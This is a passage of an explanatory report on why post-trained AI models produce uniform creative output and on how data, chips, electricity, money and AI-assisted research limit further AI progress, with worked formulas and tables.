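The best-understood cause is reward-based post-training. Developers train a reward model to predict how highly people would rate an answer, then adjust the generative model to score well on it. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that a model trained only to maximize this score could do so by always giving the same top-scoring answer, even if several others are just as good. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

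Let p0(y) be the probability that the pretrained model gives answer y, p(y) the probability after post-training, and r(y) the reward. Training looks for the p that maximises

average of r(y) − b × average of ln(p(y)/p0(y))

where both averages run over the new model's own answers. The number b is the price of moving away from the pretrained state. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so r(y) − b × ln(p(y)/p0(y)) must have the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

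p(y) ∝ p0(y) × exp(r(y)/b)

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, scaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a pretrained model has ten equally likely endings for a story, and the reward model scores one of them 1 point higher than the rest. At b = 0.5, that ending becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as each of the others, so its share rises from 10% to 7.4 / (7.4 + 9), or about 45%. At b = 0.2, it becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely, and its share rises to about 94%.

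| Setting | Share of the favoured ending | Share of each other ending | Chance that two readers get the same ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| b = 1 | 23% | 8.5% | 12% |
| b = 0.5 | 45% | 6.1% | 24% |
| b = 0.2 | 94% | 0.6% | 89% |

The other nine endings did not get worse, and the favoured one only has to be slightly better. The formula depends on r divided by b, so a reward gap of 0.1 at b = 0.02 has the same effect as a gap of 1 at b = 0.2.

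The example also suggests how models can become more repetitive without becoming more like one another. Suppose two developers start from the same ten endings and both use b = 0.2. If their reward models favour the same ending, two readers, one using each model, will see matching endings 89% of the time. If the reward models favour different endings, the two readers will see matching endings only about 1% of the time, less often than before reward training. Models across the industry will converge only if developers reward similar things. Developers may reward similar general content but different details, such as how to sign off, which would fit what Qiu and colleagues found.

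Even a weak human preference can make a model's answers much more uniform. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) analyzes the case of two possible answers. Its formula implies that if 60% of people prefer the first and the pretrained model gives each half the time, the trained model will choose the first about 88% of the time at b = 0.2. The reward may also be wrong about quality. When Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer, the reward models agreed with people noticeably less on answers that people considered about equally good. Small errors in the reward then count as real differences in quality, and a small b magnifies them.

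The formula describes the ideal result of training, but real training can produce less varied outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark answers as valid or invalid. It predicts that if a model can't reproduce the ideal spread and b is small, training will push it towards repeating a few valid answers, because a wider spread would include some invalid ones. The same formula applies to image generators fine-tuned with rewards. According to *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), they collapse towards a single highest-scoring picture as b approaches zero.

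Evidence from real models supports part of this account. Qiu and colleagues followed two open model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through post-training on example answers, then preferences, then tasks with checkable answers. The embedding distance between the two families fell from 0.252 after the first stage to 0.172 after the second and 0.164 after the third. Their wording and sentence-level content also converged. Distinctive openings, closings and headings mostly appeared in the first stage and then became more pronounced. Both families come from the same American institute, so shared training recipes may explain some of the convergence.

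Training data also affects variety, as rewards do. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examines 13 models from the OLMo 3 family on 15 tasks. The same sequence of training methods reduced the variety of the models' output by different amounts, depending on the data developers used.

### Shared data, copied answers and safety training

Different companies also train their models on much the same material. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists overlapping collections of web pages, similar designs, the same next-word objective and overlapping fine-tuning as likely reasons for the models' similarity. Wenger also suspects the shared data, according to heise's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group*. One of her results is consistent with an industry-wide cause, since five models from Meta's Llama family were hardly more alike (an average distance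 of 0.441) than models from unrelated companies (0.445).

However, shared data can't easily explain on its own why models were closer together in 2026 than in 2023, since developers were already training on the public web in 2023. Models may also be learning more from one another. Jiang and colleagues raise this possibility because some pairs from different companies were strikingly close, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 0.81. They could not test it because companies keep their training data private. Patel and colleagues likewise say that their method cannot detect distillation between developers.

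The evidence is thinnest for safety training. Developers use the same tools for it (example answers and rewards), so the formula applies to it too. A reward model that gives low scores to anything risky could make strange but harmless answers rarer along with dangerous ones. Haase and colleagues made a similar suggestion about training models not to invent facts. Testing either idea would require training two copies of a model that differ only in their safety stage and comparing the range of their stories.

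### Ways to get the variety back

The easiest way to make a model's work more varied is to change how it picks words. It chooses each word at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes unlikely words more or less common. Neuroscience News' *AI "Creativity" is More Predictable Than Human Thought*, a summary of the journal version of Wenger and Kenett's study, reports that a higher temperature made answers more varied but soon produced gibberish. A higher temperature raises the odds of every unlikely word, including wrong ones, and a long text gives wrong words many chances to appear.

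Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a subtler rule that discards improbable words more strictly when the model is confident. Nearly identical answers became rarer, but 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this result is weak evidence about other remedies. They reanalysed human ratings collected by min-p's inventors and found that min-p produced no more variety than ordinary sampling.

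Better instructions have a larger effect. Wenger and Kenett told models to be imaginative and said they were taking a creativity test in which the top score would earn them $200. The distance between models' answers on the uses test rose from 0.459 to 0.576, closing about two-fifths of the gap with people. But an instruction to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492, so part of the gain may come simply from changing the wording.

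Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, on 12 topics and 15 models. The strongest, which described the model as a poet known for startling imagery, almost tripled one measure of how many independent directions the answers varied in. Across the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers that a language model could classify to about 35%. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled. The study did not assess the quality of the metaphors. Prompts can evidently make a model's most common idea less frequent, but it is less clear that they add new ones.

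If post-training causes much of the narrowing, the pretrained model should still have the variety. Patel and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by West and Potts titled *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, where "base" means pretrained only. Base models are awkward to use, since Qiu and colleagues had to show theirs three worked examples before each request, and they are unavailable to anyone without the pretrained weights. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the loss is in the post-trained weights and does not come from reasoning before answering, so turning reasoning off won't restore the variety. In the ten-endings example at b = 0.2, the neglected endings are still possible, but a reader would need about 157 attempts on average to see any particular one.

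The most thorough remedy is to change what training rewards. The penalty keeps answers close to what the pretrained model would plausibly write and also keeps them spread out, and a single number, b, controls both effects. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* offers a method that controls them separately, and models trained this way gave more varied answers. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) notes that ordinary reward training never requires a model to cover the full range of acceptable answers. Its method instead sets a minimum quality and spreads the answers as widely as that allows. For images, *Beyond the Dirac Delta* describes a method that changes the sampling, the prompts and the training together, which reduces the collapse but isn't guaranteed to remove it.

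All these training methods need a way to measure variety. If developers use embedding distance, they may get more scattered answers without clearly more ideas, as Schaeffer and colleagues did from rewording. Developers also have little commercial reason to train for variety, because people rate chatbots one answer at a time, and a user who gets a good ghost story can't tell that many others got the same one.

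## How data, computing power and money drive the growth, and how long they can

Continued improvement depends on developers being able to spend more on each generation of models. Until about 2024 they put most of the increase into pretraining, because a fitted formula gave them a fair idea of how much the models would improve. Since then they have put more into other stages. How long the growth can last depends on which stage they are enlarging and which resources it uses up.

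### What ten times the data buys

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, the largest with just over 16 billion weights, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They then fitted this curve to the results:

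loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The loss measures a model's prediction error. Each token in a text contributes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it beforehand, and the loss is the average of these numbers. A model that gave the right token a one-in-seven chance every time would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95.

N is the number of weights, and A/N^a is the extra error from a model that is too small. D is the number of tokens in the training text, and B/D^b is the extra error from too little text. E is the error that would remain even with an enormous model and endless text, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A and B set how large the two fractions are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. This b is unrelated to the b used in reward training. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b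 = 0.28.

Ten times the data therefore multiplies the data term by 10^−0.28, or about 0.52. Each further tenfold increase roughly halves the term again, so each step needs ten times as much text as the last and lowers the term by about half as much. The table shows the formula's results for two real models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and two imaginary ones.

| Model | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
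| Gopher: 280 billion weights, 300 billion tokens | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla: 70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla with ten times the data | 0.083 | 0.086 | 1.86 |
| Ten times the data and ten times the weights | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the model in the last row needs a hundred times as much compute as Chinchilla. The extra compute halves the part of the error that developers can reduce, from about 0.25 to 0.12.

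The models in the first two rows cost about the same to train. Developers had been following 2020 advice from Kaplan and colleagues to use extra compute mainly to make models larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should double the training data whenever they double a model's size, and Chinchilla beat the much larger Gopher on a wide range of tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the resulting rule of thumb at about 20 tokens per weight, but adds that this only minimises loss for a fixed training budget. Many developers now deliberately train small models on far more data than that, because small models are cheaper to run.

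Hoffmann and colleagues' figures are less certain for models much bigger than the ones in their experiment, so the finding of diminishing returns is more reliable than any particular figure. They estimated the best mix of model size and training data in more than one way, and the results diverge at large sizes. For a model with a trillion weights, one method gives 26.5 trillion tokens and the fitted formula gives 94.1 trillion.

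### Why a better predictor may not write better stories

When the loss falls from 1.94 to 1.86, the model gives about 8% more probability, on average, to the token that actually comes next. The average covers everything in the text, including spelling, brackets and the second halves of names. The whole improvement could come from legal boilerplate and football results, while the model writes dialogue exactly as it did before.

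A deeper problem is that predicting well and writing well are different jobs. A perfect predictor of published stories would produce clichés as often as people do, because the next word in a story is often part of a cliché. The lowest value the formula can reach is E, where the model matches human writing, including the bad writing, and nothing in the formula rewards a model for going beyond that.

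Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to text, and a separate check on computer code gave similar results, but they did not test pictures. Image generators commonly learn by removing noise from damaged pictures, so their error is measured in different units from a text model's and has no fixed relation to whether people like the pictures.

Hou and colleagues' scores fit this reading fairly well, since scale seems to have bought competence more than originality.

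Pretraining still seems to be improving. In November 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI had published the perplexity of its pretrained models over time, and that it had improved. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.94 is a perplexity of about 7, as if the model were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. OpenAI suggested that other companies publish theirs too, as a measure for pacing AI development. In the same newsletter, thezvi described AI writing as still remarkably bad. This is only one critic's opinion, but it suggests that pretraining can improve while the writing remains poor.

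### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since 2024 developers have relied on two other uses of compute. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Models trained heavily this way learn to write out long workings before they reply, so people call them reasoning models. The second use is letting a finished model write longer workings, which takes more compute at run time.

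Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, wrote that developers now train all major general-purpose models this way. They found that the gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs and were most striking on tasks where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Epoch argued that OpenAI gained more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than it would have from a bigger pretraining run. It expected the next generation to need more training compute again.

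Some arithmetic shows why it was a temporary bargain. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget and pretraining takes the other 99%.

| Increase in reinforcement learning | Total training budget, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.09 times |
| 100 times | 1.99 times |
| 1,000 times | about 11 times |

The first tenfold increase costs almost nothing, but the third costs as much as enlarging everything. The leading developers no longer publish the figures, so outsiders can't tell how far along each company is.

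Reinforcement learning also needs tasks with answers that a program can mark. Andrew Ho left OpenAI to build training datasets because he thinks most work lacks such tasks. In The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he argues that even when we can watch a person do a job well, it is hard to know whether doing it differently would have turned out better or worse. He expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data, which he hopes to sell them, so the figure is partly a sales pitch. But the problem he describes is real, and a short story is an extreme case of it. Since only a reward model can mark a story, more reinforcement learning on stories could easily make them more alike.

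Longer reasoning at run time is limited by its recurring cost. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every user, but the operator pays for reasoning again with each request. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes estimates of the electricity that models use to answer a medium-length request. GPT-5 used about 8.4 watt-hours at its low reasoning setting, 13.1 at medium and 21.9 at high. Developers can recover some of this cost by training the next model on the best of the long answers, so that it reaches them with less work, but how much they can recover is an open question.

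For creative work, a model could use the extra compute to write twenty drafts of a story instead of one, but a person or another model would then have to pick the best. An AI judge that scores as generously as the one Tutone and colleagues tested would not help with that choice.

### The trend up to late 2026

The broadest measure of general ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. A point on the index has no natural meaning. The scale simply puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch's own pages, including *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), give these scores for models that led the index:

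| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

That is about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and about 14 points a year from o1 to Astra.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the speed-up is real. It uses four measures: the index, a combined mathematics score, a set of machine-learning coding tasks called WeirdML V2, and the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The researchers tried eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity on a particular date. They fitted each curve to the data up to some point, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then moved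 the point forward and repeated the test.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of faster progress. Two separate straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a sudden jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning models. Other upward-bending curves fit single measures nearly as well, so the exact speed is uncertain. But two straight lines mean a shift to a faster steady pace, which is a weaker claim than continuing acceleration.

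WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such tasks. The test could also have missed a modest change, because it has only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models. It is still the most relevant of the four measures for creative work, because the other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically. Epoch warns that harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much.

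According to The Decoder's article, Cambridge researcher Adam Hunt thinks AI models keep improving at code and complex mathematics while their language quality and simple logic stagnate or get worse, though he is only about 40% confident in this. The flat scores that Haase and colleagues found on the word test fit this view.

AI can also improve faster on tests than at real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The real tasks OpenAI's models could complete were much shorter than METR-style extrapolations imply, and the gap grew from June to October 2026. He explains that tests need tasks with a clear pass or fail, which real work seldom provides. Writing fiction almost never has such a clear standard.

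### Human-made text, images and video

Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, and the supply of human-written text is limited. Stanford HAI cites a projection by Epoch AI that developers could use it up between 2026 and 2032. The projection is based on an estimate of roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. If a model already trains on 30 trillion, its training data can grow only another tenfold.

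For a model with a trillion weights, the formula predicts that the last increase, from 30 to 300 trillion tokens, lowers the loss from about 1.79 to 1.76, which is less than 2%. This figure is rough because it is far outside the range of the original experiment. It suggests that running out of text would be less dramatic than it sounds, because models already have most of the benefit of more text. For the same reason, more text is unlikely to bring another leap.

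Developers can train a model on the same text more than once. Chinchilla's training already went through its copy of Wikipedia about 3.4 times and its main collection of web pages 1.24 times. Developers can also choose better text. Stanford HAI reports that an open model with about 32 billion weights matched one almost 90 times larger on several benchmarks through careful data selection and the removal of duplicates, though the report's main example is a mathematics competition. AI-written text has not yet proved to be a full substitute for human writing in pretraining.

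Private archives are another source of training data. The *New York Times* licensed its content to Amazon for training in May 2025, and Meta was reportedly talking to news organisations around the same time. A publisher's backlist of novels might improve creative ability more than a much larger number of web pages would, since fine-tuning on single authors improved Chakrabarty and colleagues' models.

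Estimates for images and video are older and rougher. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI suggested that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the data available for training. This estimate is mostly a judgement about how much a language model can learn from a picture. Video generators learn mainly from video, and their limit may be access, since a few companies, such as YouTube's owner Google, hold a large part of the world's video.

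### Chips

Stanford HAI estimates that by the end of 2025 the world's AI chips had the computing power of about 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and that this capacity had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The figures come from company revenues and analysts' reports, so the trend is more reliable than the exact count. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) claims a thousandfold increase since the start of 2022, but growth of 3.3 times a year would give a little over a hundredfold in four years.

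At 3.3 times a year, the world's chip capacity grows a hundredfold in under four years. If developers used the same share of it to train each new model, and had enough training text, they could halve the reducible part of the loss about every four years. In practice, they also need those chips to answer users' requests, and longer reasoning makes each request use more computing power.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips, and three firms lead in the fast memory that goes with them. The growth rate therefore depends on how quickly these few firms can build factories, however much customers are willing to pay.

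### Electricity, and the towns that voted no

AI data centres had about 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, up from 13.5 a year earlier, according to Stanford HAI. New York state's peak demand is about 31 gigawatts. The estimate multiplies the rated power of the chips sold by about 2.5 to allow for cooling, networks and other equipment, so it measures what the sites could draw, not what they use. If capacity kept growing that fast, it would pass 300 gigawatts by the end of 2028, about ten times New York's peak demand. That is hard to believe, and more efficient chips won't make up for slower growth in power, because the best ones do only about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago.

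Local politics has become a constraint too. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided on dozens of ballot measures about data centres, and nearly all the results went against the industry. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 measures, while *US midterms* (Thornton and Ford, 2026) counts at least 45. The lists include different measures, but all of them show the same exception, Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 800 people, where about three-quarters of voters voted against slowing down industrial projects.

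Some measures ban data centres outright, while others set a time limit or restrict size, water or power. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on any site that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it. In Ohio, all 18 communities with a measure on the ballot voted for limits. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) adds that voters in Piqua, one of the 18, also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, after they approved a project by Meta. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes a canvasser in Florida who heard about utility bills and data centres at almost every door.

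So far, local bans have delayed very little. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* (2026) reports that more than 300 earlier bans had delayed only three developments, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected 38 gigawatts to start operating by 2027. A developer that meets resistance can try another town. The company building in Harwood had first looked at nearby Fargo.

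Statewide rules would be harder to avoid. Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governor's race that day, has called for an immediate halt to data-centre projects until the state has thorough regulation. Campaigners in Ohio want a constitutional amendment on the 2027 ballot that would ban data centres drawing more than 25 megawatts. According to Stanford HAI, the largest training runs have drawn more than 100 megawatts, so the ban would prevent runs of that size at any single site in Ohio but still allow smaller sites that answer users' requests. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, as their largest projects run late. Such a limit would make better models harder to train but would do much less to stop people using existing ones.

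### Money

Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) puts the capital spending of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at $241 billion in 2024 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware, counting after the first-quarter results, put the first four companies' plans for 2026 at about $725 billion. Not all of this is for AI. These plans would roughly triple spending in two years, and another tripling by 2028 would bring it to more than $2 trillion, about 7% of the American economy.

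The cost of a single leading model is less certain. Second Thoughts puts it at billions of dollars, well above the hundreds of millions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It finds that only five companies have been able to spend that much, three of them without much success. The higher figure probably includes experiments, failed runs and salaries as well as the final training run.

Investors will fund this growth only while they expect a return. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, reports that companies worldwide invested $581.7 billion in AI in 2025, up 130% on the year before. Ho argues that the leading laboratories chronically lose money because they must keep paying for new models to stay ahead of cheaper rivals. thezvi mentions a steep fall in the stock market in November 2026, large enough for President Trump to intervene. A loss of confidence would stop growth faster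 than shortages of text or power, which develop over years, because a company can cancel an order for chips in a day.

### Two verdicts from Stanford

Two assessments that Stanford HAI published in 2026 seem to contradict each other. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), released in April, says that AI capability is accelerating and "is not plateauing". AI100, a study hosted by the same institute that reports every five years, published its third report on 10 November. Its 12-person panel, led by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, concluded that scaling is running short of good new data and that compute for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*.

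The headline goes further than the panel did. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, lists the report's 12 takeaways. The one on scaling is that data and compute constraints are shifting the frontier towards reasoning at run time. The last is that the pace of the past five years is unprecedented and, if it continues, the next five should be just as surprising. The panel is describing constraints on scaling and the AI Index is describing results, so the two accounts are mostly compatible.

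| Question | AI100 panel, November | AI Index, April | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are models still improving? | Yes, at an unprecedented pace | Yes, and faster than before | Only over "faster" |
| Is good human-made data running short? | Yes | Possibly between 2026 and 2032, with no proven substitute in pretraining | Hardly |
| Can developers afford more compute? | It costs too much | Capacity and spending are at record levels | Yes |
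| Is AI earning back its cost? | "Not yet paying its way" | Revenue is rising fast, and so are costs | Little |
| Will leading models keep getting bigger? | Expects smaller ones | Training compute is still rising | Yes, about the future |

The Index claims too much about acceleration. Part of its evidence is a rise in scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. Epoch AI rated that test as flawed in September 2026, and OpenAI had already reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The Epoch Capabilities Index is better evidence and shows a faster but steady pace.

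The disagreement about compute matters most for how long growth can last. Record spending counts against the panel because it shows that companies can still find the money, but it doesn't show that the spending is worthwhile. The panel found no sign of AI's benefits in national economic figures or in companies' returns. It will have been right about the method if scores keep rising without the largest training runs of 2027 and 2028 being much bigger than those of 2026, and wrong, at least for now, if those runs are much bigger.

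We can conclude little about creative ability from either verdict. The evidence in the AI Index is mostly about science questions, mathematics, code and software agents, and Lynch lists coherent, realistic video among the things models still do badly. For stories and pictures, a shortage of text or electricity may matter less than the lack of reliable feedback on which of a model's attempts are good.

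## Better methods and AI that helps to build AI

Shortages of text, chips or money matter less if developers can get more out of what they already have. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, which means reaching the same result with less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If training a model of a given quality took 1,000 chips for a month last year and takes 500 chips for a month now, efficiency has doubled. Chinchilla is a real example of this progress, since it outperformed Gopher with about the same training compute.

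### How fast the methods improve

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered more than 200 results that language models achieved on two standard collections of text between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. A halving time of h months is the same as a yearly gain of 2^(12/h), so the interval is wide:

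| Halving time | Efficiency gain per year | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 7.8 years |

Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the part of a model's error that developers can reduce. Better methods alone might achieve the same reduction in under three years, or they might take nearly eight.

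More recently, Cunningham and colleagues reported that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. That is close to the middle estimate, but GPT-2 is now very easy to match, and methods that match it quickly may help less with a large model.

Suppose a developer trains a new model each year with 100 units of compute, while its methods become three times as efficient every year. After one year, its model is as good as one that would have needed 300 units with the old methods. After two years the equivalent is 900 units, and after four years it is 8,100. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so methods improving at this rate would add almost as much as the growth in hardware. If a developer had both, its effective compute would grow about tenfold a year. If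 its chip supply stopped growing, each tenfold gain would take about two years instead of one.

The example is probably too generous, because the gain from better methods depends on how much compute a model gets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) shows this experimentally. For very small models, all the tested innovations together gave only about 7.9 times the efficiency of the LSTM, an older network design. The gains were much larger at the scale of 2023 models, but 72% of them, measured in logarithms, came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, the design behind most current language models. If the total gain were a hundredfold, the transformer would account for a factor of about 28 and everything else for less than 4. Most of the remainder came from the change in balance that produced Chinchilla.

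A steady yearly rate is therefore an average over a few rare jumps, and nobody can plan when the next one will come. A developer whose computing power isn't growing might also miss it, since a design that helps only at large scale can look unremarkable in a small experiment. A shortage of text may be less of an obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Ho and colleagues that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that newer methods learn as much as older ones from less text.

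### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until recently, people did most of this research. If models take over some of it, each generation can help to build the next one faster, which is called recursive self-improvement. The most detailed outside evidence on whether this is happening comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let METR's staff examine internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use from 12 August to 29 October, and the staff also held about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

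METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, so Anthropic made about two years of earlier progress in one. The other estimates vary a good deal:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
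| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.1, there is hardly any acceleration to explain. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would also make recent progress look faster by comparison.

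The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. METR's tests of public models give some support to the view that progress is speeding up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November that the abilities most relevant to AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

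METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its very uncertain guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. If the pace has doubled, the simplest reading is that without AI's help Anthropic would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Most of the help still comes from researchers using AI as an assistant. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the work.

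Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and say which ones depended on the missing material. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, the best current methods are not public, which weakens the premise that enough people know how to build a leading model.

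### When the feedback would sustain itself

A faster pace does not have to keep getting faster. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no more human researchers and no more compute. Their basic condition is an inequality:

s + r × c > 1

Here c is the percentage by which models' ability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and r is the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when ability rises by 1%. Their product measures the strength of the loop in which better methods make better models, which then find better methods. The remaining term, s, covers the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. When s is below 1, ideas are getting harder to find, because the same researchers achieve a smaller percentage improvement each year.

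If s = 0.4, c = 0.5 and r = 0.8, then s + cr = 0.8. Doubling efficiency then multiplies the flow of improvements by only 1.74 (2^0.8), so the growth rate falls by about 13%. If better models raised r to 1.4, the total would be 1.1, the flow would be multiplied by 2.14 and growth would speed up by about 7%. These numbers are made up, but it is fairly well established that s is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Bloom and colleagues that found s well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed ever more research effort. To keep growth from slowing, AI's help (cr) has to make up the difference between s and 1.

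Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the figure at roughly 9% since the arrival of coding agents, programs that write and run code with little supervision. They conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining, but that the figure has been rising and could pass the threshold soon. Two of them work at METR, whose later finding at Anthropic is compatible with theirs because Anthropic's inputs were growing. The pace can double while a company keeps adding compute for its AI assistants, even if the loop would fade without the added compute.

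The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a shortfall of less than twofold. The two estimates start from different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues relied on reports of how much faster engineers work with AI, and Naam gives more weight to how little extra research OpenAI's heavy use of AI produced. The published measures differ enormously:

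| Company | Measure | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tokens used per researcher | 124 times |
| Anthropic | Staff's own estimate of their productivity with AI | 12 times |
| Anthropic | Lines of code per engineer per day | 8 times |
| OpenAI | Experiments run per researcher | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic | Growth rate of index scores | 1.9 times |

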